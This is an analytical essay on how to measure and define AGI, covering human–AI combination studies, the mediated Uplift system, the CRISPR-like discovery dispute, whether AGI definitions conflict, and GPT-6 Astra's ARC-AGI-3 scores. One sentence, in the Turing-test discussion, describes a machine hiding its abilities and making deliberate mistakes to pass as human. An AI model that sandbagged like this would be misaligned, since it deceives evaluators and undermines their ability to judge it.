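The comparison is fair only if the people get the same time and tools in both conditions, apart from the machine. Each round also needs new questions of equal difficulty, or the group may remember earlier answers. For a system that learns, the tester should also test a copy with an empty memory. If that copy answered 20 questions, then 15 of the machine's 35 answers came from what it had learned in use, and the machine should get credit for them.

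### What experiments on people and AI have found

Researchers have made this three-way comparison many times with ordinary AI tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Two of the tasks show how differently it can turn out:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
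| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. On the birds, the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and her coauthors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

To compare such different tasks, they used an effect size called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If the typical spread were 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 would mean a difference of 6.4 points.

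On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). There were losses on tasks that involved choosing between options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

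Nearly all of these experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies and updates the analysis automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports much the same pattern for generative AI in the system's October 2026 results, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever of people or AI did better alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review, so it could contain errors they missed.

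Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the new analysis came with a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people improved on what the AI could do by itself. The 2019 study of the mediated system also left out this comparison, which is common.

The average loss may partly reflect how researchers design their experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned whether their answers were right. The typical participant did 30 trials in one session without feedback. When the AI explained its advice, combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or AI alone if people also got feedback (*g* = 0.30) and to do worse without it (−0.31).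 None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so something else could explain the difference. Still, mediators who work with a system for two years have far more chance to learn its weaknesses than people who use it for half an hour.

A conversation also seems to help more than a single piece of advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. People's accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, even though Llama alone did worse than they did.

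People improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. This looks more like joint work than pooling. In a second set of experiments, where people received fixed advice and couldn't reply, they did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at answering the questions. People who worked better with the AI were better at working out what it knew. A mediated system's score therefore depends on how well its mediators work with the AI, as well as on what they know, so a tester should try the system with several groups of people. The models in this study date from 2024, and a much stronger model would leave people less to add.

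People and AI can work well together without either learning anything. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI, based on over 2,100 written case descriptions. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI alone because the two made systematically different mistakes, which cancelled out. Accuracy improved when an AI was added to a group of doctors or a doctor to a group of AIs. However large Uplift's success was, part of it could have come from the same effect.

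None of this directly measures the kind of mediation Uplift used. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person decided after an AI gave its input, whereas in Uplift the software decided after people gave theirs. The experiments do show that a group's score can't stand in for its software's score, which may be higher or lower. The hotel review group's score of 69% overstates what its people could do and understates what its AI could do.

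### What remains when the people leave

A single test measures a system at one moment, but the claim that Uplift was learning concerns what it kept. Four learners that all depend on people look very different once the people have gone:

| Learner | What people provide | What remains | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild | Lessons and corrections | Knowledge, skills and the ability to learn more | Teaching |
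| Uplift | Ideas and emotional values for its current thoughts | A stored graph, and perhaps short answers | Most or all of its thinking, on Kelley's account |
| Chatbot trained on human ratings | Comparisons of answers, before release | Nearly everything it could do before | Further training on ratings |
| Agent under human supervision | Goals, approvals and some corrections | Whatever it can do without the corrections | Permission to act |

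A learner can depend on other people and still be generally intelligent, as a schoolchild is. A child would never learn to speak without other people, and adults also learn most of what they know from others. But a child can use the abilities she has gained without those people present. A ten-year-old can do long division after the teacher goes home, and can work out how to play a new game by trying it.

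A chatbot trained on human ratings is like the child in that it answers just as well the day after the raters leave. It is worse than she is at continuing to learn, unless it has a memory or its makers train it again. This difference matters to someone who defines AGI by learning rather than by performance.

Uplift is the reverse of the chatbot. It was supposed to keep learning for as long as it ran, but if Kelley was right, it could not think without people. Its stored graph would have remained on disk without them. If Atreides' later claim of independence is true of Uplift, the system is closer to the child. The team could have settled this by removing the mediators for a month and recording what the system did.

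An agent under supervision is the hardest to classify, because supervisors do two different things. Some only give permission, while others notice that the agent has misunderstood the problem and tell it what to do instead. A tester can distinguish the two by replacing the supervisor with a program that approves everything, in a simulated setting where mistakes do no harm. If the agent does equally well, the supervisor was contributing safety but no intelligence. If it does much worse, it was closer to a mediated system than it looked.

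Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes something close to such a test. The company's Mythos Preview model designed proteins for one target at a time, in several 24-hour sessions, with minimal human involvement after the initial prompt. Its overall hit rate was 35.1%. Anthropic expected better results from expert protein designers, especially if they guided the model as it worked. If the experts did get better results, the difference between their hit rate and 35.1% would measure what guidance adds. The initial prompt also needs checking, because a long prompt can contain much of an expert's thinking.

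### Who found the CRISPR-like enzyme system

A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to work out afterwards what people contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, and that scientists then tested the findings in the laboratory. In early October, nobody yet knew what the system was for.

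Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The researchers say they had studied the structures involved since 2022, and they had shared their work with Claude while using it.

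People could have influenced the discovery in at least two ways. The agents might have picked up the Copenhagen team's ideas from that team's conversations with Claude. Anthropic denied this, saying that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic's scientists might also have steered the agents towards a promising place to look. Mestre thought the second explanation more likely and did not allege deliberate copying.

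How much credit the agents deserve depends heavily on whether people steered them. Searching 200,000 sequences in 21 hours is impressive either way, but deciding which sequences to search and what would count as interesting can be the harder part of a discovery. If people made those decisions, the agents were excellent assistants, but if the agents made them, they were doing something much closer to the work of Bennett's artificial scientist.

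The three-way comparison is difficult to apply here. The Copenhagen team's result doesn't show what people can do alone, because its members had been using Claude too. A result for the machine alone would need a new run, with a prompt that names no particular family of enzymes and a model that has had no access to either group's findings. That gets harder to arrange once the discovery is in the news. Anthropic could still publish the original prompts and a log of every instruction its scientists gave during the search, which would show how much they steered the search.

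Whatever the log showed, the case would differ from Uplift's. Even on Mestre's account, people gave the agents a direction and the agents then did a lot of work unaided, whereas Uplift's mediators worked directly on its thoughts.

### Proposals for joint and collective intelligence

Some researchers aim to keep people inside the system. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, of Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that AI companies should focus on "co-improving" AI rather than AI that improves itself. Co-improving AI would work with human researchers on every stage of AI research, from choosing ideas to running experiments. They expect this to be faster and safer than leaving people out, and hope that people and AI will both become more capable, eventually reaching what they call co-superintelligence.

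Their proposal resembles the case Uplift's builders made for mediation, but it avoids the confusion over the name, because readers would not expect "co-superintelligence" to mean a machine that thinks by itself. The people are also supposed to improve, which adds something to measure. If the researchers in the invented example went from answering 60 questions alone to answering 70 after a year of working with the machine, that would be part of the project's success even if the machine had learned nothing.

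The main doubt is how long people would have much to add. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger side. Weston and Foerster could reply that those systems weren't built for collaboration, and that besides improving accuracy, people also decide what the research should be for. Nobody has yet tested the first reply with a research system much better than its human colleagues. The second would hold even if such tests found that people made the results less accurate.

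Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general ability might first appear in a network made up entirely of AI agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this a "patchwork AGI". One agent might be good at finding data, another at statistics and another at writing, and the network could do jobs that no member could do alone. They worry that safety researchers who examine one model at a time would miss such a system. They suggest letting agents trade with each other only in controlled markets, with records, reputations and human oversight.

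A patchwork AGI would be an artificial version of Vinge's pack, so the objection about the word "artificial" wouldn't apply to it. But Wang and Goertzel had earlier reported that most AGI researchers didn't believe a bundle of special-purpose systems would ever be general. Unlike a chess program and a medical program in the same box, the agents in a patchwork AGI can pass work to one another and agree on who does what. Testers could investigate whether that coordination is enough for general intelligence by comparing the network with its best member, as they would with a group of people and machines.

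People could easily end up in such a network too. An agent that can't do some step might pay a person to do it, as software on Mechanical Turk already does. A tester could then remove the people. If the network found another way to do the step, it didn't need the people. If one job in a thousand failed, it would still be reasonable to call the network artificial. If most jobs failed, the network would have the same problem as Uplift, however many agents it had.

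## Which definitions of AGI contradict each other

Even if everyone agreed that Uplift's mediators were helpers outside the system, people could still disagree about whether the software was an AGI, because they might define AGI differently.

These definitions differ but don't contradict each other, although commentators often call them incompatible. Huxiu's column on GPT-6 lists four as incompatible: OpenAI's, based on economic value; Chollet's, based on efficient learning; Google DeepMind's, based on a profile of mental abilities; and Anthropic's, based on speeding up research. A machine that learned quickly, had the full range of human mental abilities, did most paid work by itself and sped up research would meet all four, though a system might meet one of them years before another.

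No system can meet two definitions of AGI that contradict each other. Finding out which published definitions do requires comparing them in pairs.

### Four relations between definitions

A definition can be treated as a condition that each possible system either meets or fails. Two conditions, A and B, can then be related in four ways:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A implies B | Every possible system that meets A also meets B | A: doing every job as well as people do. B: doing most jobs that well |
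| A and B overlap | Some existing system meets both, but a system can meet one without the other | A: passing for human in a short chat. B: solving olympiad mathematics problems |
| A and B are jointly possible | No known system meets both, but one could | A: driving a truck across America. B: writing a bestseller |
| A and B contradict each other | No possible system meets both | A: working without human help. B: including human helpers by definition |

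Two definitions of AGI contradict each other if no system could ever meet both. One possible system that meets both, even an imaginary one, is enough to show that they don't contradict each other. If someone builds such a system, the definitions then overlap in practice.

Most of the concrete tests proposed for AGI differ enormously in difficulty but don't contradict each other, because one very capable machine could pass them all. The easiest requires a program only to beat chance on a multiple-choice test it wasn't trained on. Others require it to win a court case against a human lawyer, or to write a bestselling book from a prompt of one paragraph at most. One of the hardest requires a machine to do anything that any human can do with a computer. The exception is the view that no machine could ever be general enough, which contradicts every other definition because no machine could satisfy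 it.

Definitions can also conflict as claims about what "AGI" means. The term can't mean both a machine that does most jobs and one that does every job, even though a machine that does every job would satisfy both definitions. Subasioglu and Subasioglu suggest that rival definitions of intelligence may answer different questions using the same word.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the values behind the definitions incompatible, but the definitions themselves can still be compatible. Someone who thinks physical work matters and someone who thinks it doesn't could both call a robot that is good at everything AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that three of the best-known definitions measure three different quantities. One system could still meet all three definitions, just as one person can be tall, heavy and old.

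### Autonomy and human-like thinking

OpenAI's charter requires a high degree of autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomy out of their score, and Morris and colleagues grade it separately. Neither group rules it out, so an autonomous machine could satisfy all three definitions.

*Definitional alignment* checks whether each definition makes clear if autonomy is required, excluded or graded. "Excluded" could mean that testers ignore autonomy or that an AGI must not have it. Only the second meaning would contradict the charter. A cautious company could create this contradiction by defining AGI as a system that never acts without a person's approval.

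The paper gives the charter's definition only a middling mark on this point, on the grounds that it doesn't state a position on autonomy. This is odd, since the definition begins with the words "highly autonomous".

Definitions also differ on whether a machine has to think as people do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results. Their framework is about the first, while Morris and colleagues consider only results. A machine that reasoned like a person and performed as well as one would satisfy both, and people show that this combination is possible.

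Two definitions of AGI contradict each other only if one requires a process that the other rules out. A definition that reserved the term AGI for AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would contradict Wang's, which requires an intelligent system to be finite. Legg and Hutter avoid this contradiction by placing AIXI at the top of a scale that also includes less capable systems.

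### Human level as a floor or a ceiling

Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to "match or exceed" a well-educated adult, which makes human level a minimum. Some people treat it as a maximum, at least implicitly, by talking as if a machine stops being an AGI once it becomes a superintelligence. A strict maximum would contradict AI Impacts' definition, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task.

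Few published definitions include such a ceiling. Morris and colleagues, for example, make superintelligence the highest level of general AI, so a superintelligence is still an AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean what he would call superintelligence.

A superhuman machine could pass the Turing test by hiding abilities that would give it away, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly. Turing saw this problem and expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The test therefore doesn't set an upper limit on a machine's abilities.

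### All problems or human problems

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Legg and Hutter chose to write about "universal" intelligence because they considered human intelligence "far too limited" a standard. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an early paper on their measure, Legg and Hutter note that some human intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a machine and so reveal nothing about its intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give points for both memory and arithmetic. The two approaches disagree about what counts as evidence of intelligence, but a machine could do well on both, because being good at arithmetic doesn't lower its score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

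If "all problems" literally means all of them, a machine would have to tell whether any given program will ever finish. No possible machine can do this, so such a definition would contradict all the others, though in an uninteresting way. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's view has the same effect. She told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

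### Scores and thresholds

A score alone doesn't settle whether a system qualifies as AGI, so it can't contradict a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, and it failed to qualify only because they also set a threshold of 100%. GPT-5 would qualify under a threshold of 50%, but the two thresholds would still be compatible, since any system that reaches 100% also reaches 50%.

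Chollet's view that general intelligence is a spectrum conflicts with the claim that the spectrum has a sharp natural dividing line. But this dispute is about the concept, and it would not make any machine fail either definition.

### Machines that work alone and groups that include people

A mediated artificial superintelligence, as Uplift's builders defined it, needs people to contribute while it runs. This contradicts the AI Impacts definition, which requires "unaided machines" and so, on the natural reading, excludes systems that need such help.

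If better software had let Uplift work without its mediators, Uplift might have met the AI Impacts definition, but it would no longer have been a mediated system.

The definitions contradict each other only when people apply them to the same thing at the same time. If the software works alone on Monday and with its mediators on Tuesday, the software might meet one definition on Monday and the group might meet the other on Tuesday.

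Uplift's builders called it a "type" of AGI and never said that every AGI has to include people. A definition that accepted both mediated and standalone systems would not contradict the AI Impacts definition, because a standalone machine could meet both. A system can't be both mediated and unaided, but this makes definitions of AGI contradict each other only if one requires mediation and another requires the system to be unaided.

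### Five systems and six definitions

The table applies six definitions to five systems. The word "artificial" is ignored in the column for the educated adult. The imagined machine works alone, chooses its own research, learns as fast as the best human scientists, and does every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Definition | Educated adult | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Uplift with its mediators | Imagined machine |
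|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does almost all human mental tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by their argument | Yes, by their argument | Only if the people count | Yes |
| Has full marks on ten mental abilities | Usually not | No | No published score | No | Yes |
| Is highly autonomous and outperforms people at most valuable work | No | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Beats workers at every task, unaided and more cheaply | No | No | No | No | Yes |
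| Is an artificial scientist (Bennett) | If a scientist | Probably not | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Is a group of software and human mediators | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The first five definitions are compatible, because the imagined machine in the last column could meet them all. The first two give different results for GPT-5 because one requires more than the other. The imagined machine fails only the last definition, which is also the only one that Uplift clearly meets.

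Most adults would fail some definitions of AGI. Some people conclude that these definitions are too strict, since human beings are supposed to be the standard example of general intelligence. Others reply that "human level" can refer to what people can do collectively. Comparing a system with one person or with many people is reasonable, but the collective standard is much higher, because no individual can do all the work that a hospital does.

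Even the adult's "no" on most work depends on whether we count workers or occupations. A quick learner might manage the jobs of half of all workers, since so many people work as cashiers, cleaners or assembly-line workers. Managing half of the occupations on a list is much harder, because surgeons and cashiers each count once.

Whether GPT-6 Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI is disputed, partly because the definition combines several conditions. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office work. That score counts against the condition that a system outperform people, although it doesn't translate directly into a share of the economy.

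*Definitional alignment* similarly compares how different definitions apply to the claim that systems from 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim could hold under a definition based on performance if the chosen tasks were broad enough, but it failed under definitions based on human abilities or efficient learning. "Levels of AGI" put the systems at its "Emerging" level. Under a definition based on jobs, the claim couldn't be decided without evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy.

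Some of this disagreement comes from the phrase "outperform a well-educated adult", which can mean beating the adult at 90 of 100 chosen tasks or matching the adult on each of ten abilities. A system with no long-term memory could meet the first standard but not the second.

New models can change these results, but not whether two definitions contradict each other. In 2025, the best competition entry solved 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's tests of learning. Astra did well on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness, though scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four skills that the newer test covers: exploring, building a model of the surroundings, setting goals, and planning. Astra's performance makes it much harder to argue that it learns too slowly to be an AGI, though ARC Prize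 still doesn't claim that it is one.

Huxiu's column also argues that people would stop arguing if AGI had arrived, so the size of the disagreement is evidence that it hasn't. This doesn't follow, because no machine can satisfy everyone as long as some people hold contradictory definitions. The imagined machine meets five of the six definitions, and anyone who insisted on the sixth would still object.

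### "The Relativity of AGI"

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks. The paper writes the claim like this:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

- A is the system.
- T is the set of tasks it might face, and μ is how often each one comes up.
- Π is the measure of how well it does.
- B is its budget of computing power, memory, time, practice and outside tools.

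To be an AGI relative to these choices, a system has to meet nine conditions. It must be broad, adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints. The condition for breadth is:

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

If θ is 70 points and δ is 10%, the system has to score at least 70 on at least 90% of the tasks it might draw.

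Majumdar's definition requires that access to tools raise the system's average performance by a set amount. A system that already did everything perfectly couldn't improve, so it wouldn't be an AGI. The definition therefore contradicts, presumably by accident, any definition that requires perfect performance without tools.

Majumdar's budget covers questions to an "oracle", an outside source of answers. A human mediator could be one, though Majumdar doesn't discuss them. The same software might then be an AGI if its budget allows five mediators, but not if it allows none. This is a neat way to describe the dispute about Uplift, but it doesn't settle which budget to use.

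**Dependence on the chosen tasks.** Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of desk tasks and 40% of physical tasks, and the pass mark is 80%. Its result depends on the mix:

90% desk, 10% physical: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, a pass

50% desk, 50% physical: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%, a fail

This is the paper's most useful result, and it assumes only that the system is better at some tasks than at others. The proof uses an extreme case in which each mix contains a single task, but more realistic mixes lead to the same conclusion.

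However, whether a system passes doesn't always depend on the mix of tasks. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average across all mixes equals its score on its worst task. If it scores 85 on its worst task and the pass mark is an average of 80, it passes whatever the mix. The theorem therefore shows that a system could pass under any mix by doing well enough on every task, although Majumdar presents it as ruling out AGI that doesn't depend on the mix.

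**Fragility.** Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix can stop a system from being an AGI, provided there is at least one task it fails. The proof replaces part of the test with a task of that kind. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the system fails on 4%. If a tester replaces a share η of the test, the new failure rate is:

0.04 × (1 − η) + η

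This exceeds 10% only when η is more than 6.25%. A change of one in sixteen questions, all chosen because the system fails them, isn't arbitrarily small. The theorem itself requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate, which would be 10% here. Tiny changes are enough only if the system is already at the limit, and the same is true of a person who passes an exam by one mark.

The result on robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar concludes that a guarantee fails if a change to the tasks causes problems with any probability above zero, but the proof works only for guarantees that allow no problems. A guarantee that allows problems on 5% of tasks still holds if rewording causes them on 1%.

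**Practice and new tasks.** One of the theorems is rather encouraging for anyone who wants to test a system that learns. It limits the average gap between performance on the tasks a system has practised and performance on new tasks from the same mix:

gap ≤ √(2I / n)

Here performance runs from 0 to 1, n is the number of practice tasks, and I measures how much the finished system depends on which practice tasks it got. If I is 2 and n is 400, the gap is at most 0.1. A smaller I means a smaller gap, so the formula implies that a small I makes practice results more trustworthy, although Majumdar infers the opposite. Memorising every correction would tend to make I large, so a mediated system that did this could perform much better on familiar questions than on new ones.

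**Undecidability.** Majumdar claims that no computer program can reliably certify AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do when they run. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Majumdar assumes that being an AGI is such a behaviour, and that some systems within the budget have it and others don't.

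Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited time and computing power, so a tester can stop a system when its budget runs out. Given a list of 1,000 tasks, the tester can run the system on all of them and count the successes, repeating the tasks if the results vary by chance. Even without a budget, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but it's easy to see that a program that only prints "hello" will.

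Majumdar concludes that an AI can't safely base its self-improvement on certifying its own generality. This would be a problem only for an AI that required such a certificate. Another AI could test each new version of itself on a thousand tasks and keep it if it did better than the old one, as engineers do with ordinary software.

The paper also calls AGI forecasts "category errors" if they don't specify the tasks. This is a fair criticism of someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" without specifying further. It is a much weaker criticism of the AI Impacts surveys, which asked about every task and described what success would mean.

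### The argument from Russell's paradox

Some critics argue that "human-level intelligence" is logically impossible, and they compare it to the paradox that Bertrand Russell found in set theory in 1901.

Mathematicians had assumed that any description picks out a set, such as the set of all even numbers. Russell asked about R, the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If R contains itself, it doesn't fit its own description, so it can't contain itself. If it doesn't contain itself, it fits the description, so it must. Either way:

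R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R

Mathematicians avoided the paradox by restricting how people can form sets. They start with an existing set A and select the members that have property P, written {x ∈ A : P(x)}, instead of collecting everything that has the property, written {x : P(x)}.

The critics argue that nobody can write a complete list of human abilities, because people can think about their own thinking and learn how to learn, and each new reflection adds another ability. They compare human intelligence to a set of all sets, which standard set theory rules out, and conclude that the idea of a machine with "human-level intelligence" is just as incoherent.

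But the critics only describe a list that never ends, and they don't show that it leads to a contradiction like Russell's. Nobody can finish listing the whole numbers either, yet they form a set without contradiction. Self-reference is usually harmless too, as when a dictionary includes the word "dictionary". And if human-level intelligence were logically impossible, humans couldn't have it.

Their practical advice is much better, and it doesn't depend on the paradox. They suggest starting with a known set of tasks, such as the work of software engineers, and stating what share of it a machine can do. People can check a claim that a machine does 80% of those tasks. Majumdar also recommends naming the set. Some disagreements will remain, because someone still has to decide where one task stops and the next begins.

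### Why merging the definitions doesn't help

No system could meet all six definitions in the table, because one requires human mediators and another forbids help. The imagined machine would meet the five that don't require mediators, but a single definition combining those five would be at least as strict as the strictest of them. It would be no use to a government that wanted to prepare for a machine that does *most* jobs.

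Accepting any system that meets at least one definition has the opposite problem, because the standard is then only as strict as the easiest definition. Uplift would qualify under its builders' description. If the list included the multiple-choice test, many programs that can do little besides pass that test would also qualify.

A majority vote is less fair than it looks, because the result depends on who chooses the definitions. GPT-5 meets one of the six definitions in the table. If someone added five slightly different versions of that definition, GPT-5 would meet six out of eleven and count as AGI by majority without having changed.

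Ranking systems by several graded definitions can fail in a stranger way. Suppose three measures rank systems X, Y and Z like this:

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done | X | Y | Z |
| Human abilities | Y | Z | X |
| Speed of learning | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three measures, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so comparing them in pairs does not identify a best one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in voting in 1785.

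*Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines what happens when people merge benchmarks in this way. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One condition is that the order of any two options should depend only on how each measure ranks those two, so adding a third shouldn't change which ranks higher. Several methods of ranking AI models violate this condition.

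The paper also describes ways to avoid cycles in majority comparisons. For example, cycles don't arise if the measures rank systems in sufficiently similar patterns. This approach is less promising now that language models' abilities vary more independently than they used to.

Averaging the scores always produces a ranking, but the ranking can depend on how much weight someone chooses to give each measure. If X scores 90 for work and 30 for learning, and Y scores 50 and 60, X wins with equal weights, by 60 to 55. If learning counts twice as much as work, Y wins by about 57 to 50. *Definitional alignment* does not combine its own ratings into a single score, because the total would hide the disagreements the ratings are meant to show. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh suggests that the word "general" probably means there will never be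 a single test for AGI.

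## GPT-6 Astra judged by several definitions

Walsh was responding to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about that time, perhaps to this model. AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

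Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post in which he had put the number at 300,000. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, because Nvidia sells the chips. Huang could still be right, but his incentive is a good reason to want a definition from him.

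Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that Huang had made the same announcement in March, months before Astra's release. That time he had a modest definition, which R&D World describes as an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that briefly goes viral and then fades. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a top score would not prove AGI.

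In September, neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a level of evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim that an era has begun, as one did with the first smartphone, even though it lacked some features of today's phones. This reading fits "the AGI era" reasonably well but fits "I do think we're there" poorly.

### The tests in AGI Society's comparison

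On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. For the first two, the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The last column below gives an interpretation of the published evidence for each test.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse like a person | Probably a pass, judging by earlier models |
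| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Arguable, judging by earlier models |
| Psychological tests | Match people on a range of mental tests | No full set of scores |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve any problem that testers build from the contents of a room | No direct result |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | A fail without a robot |
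| Robot Student Test | Attend university and earn a degree | A fail without a robot |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do | A fail on the whole list, but a pass on some of the work |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to computer-generated environments | No direct result, but ARC-AGI-3 is similar |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
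| Time horizon | Complete long software tasks | No dependable figure |
| "Levels of AGI" | Show breadth and skill | At least "Emerging", and arguably "Competent" |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Succeed at eight of ten very different tasks | Not shown |

The tests that need a body reveal little about Astra's mental abilities. They matter only to someone whose definition of AGI includes physical work.

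A system that falls short of the standard in the last row could still be general, because Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage offered success on eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, not as a requirement. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped write a different standard, the one based on a well-educated adult.

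AGI Society's comparison also includes benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and automated laboratories. Other AI systems have done well on some of these, but their results aren't evidence of what Astra can do. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, wasn't Astra's work alone either. The company announced it within days of the launch. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of that proof is judging the two models together.

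### Two scores on the same games

Astra plays the turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 through a long series of requests, and the two harnesses differ in what Astra keeps from one request to the next.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward any notes Astra writes, but not the rest of its reasoning. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning and to condense long conversations.

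ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run with the standard harness cost $26,000.

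GPT-6 Astra's extra 37 points came from the combination of the model and the harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting only the harness, which can't play a game by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the company changed two settings and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3.

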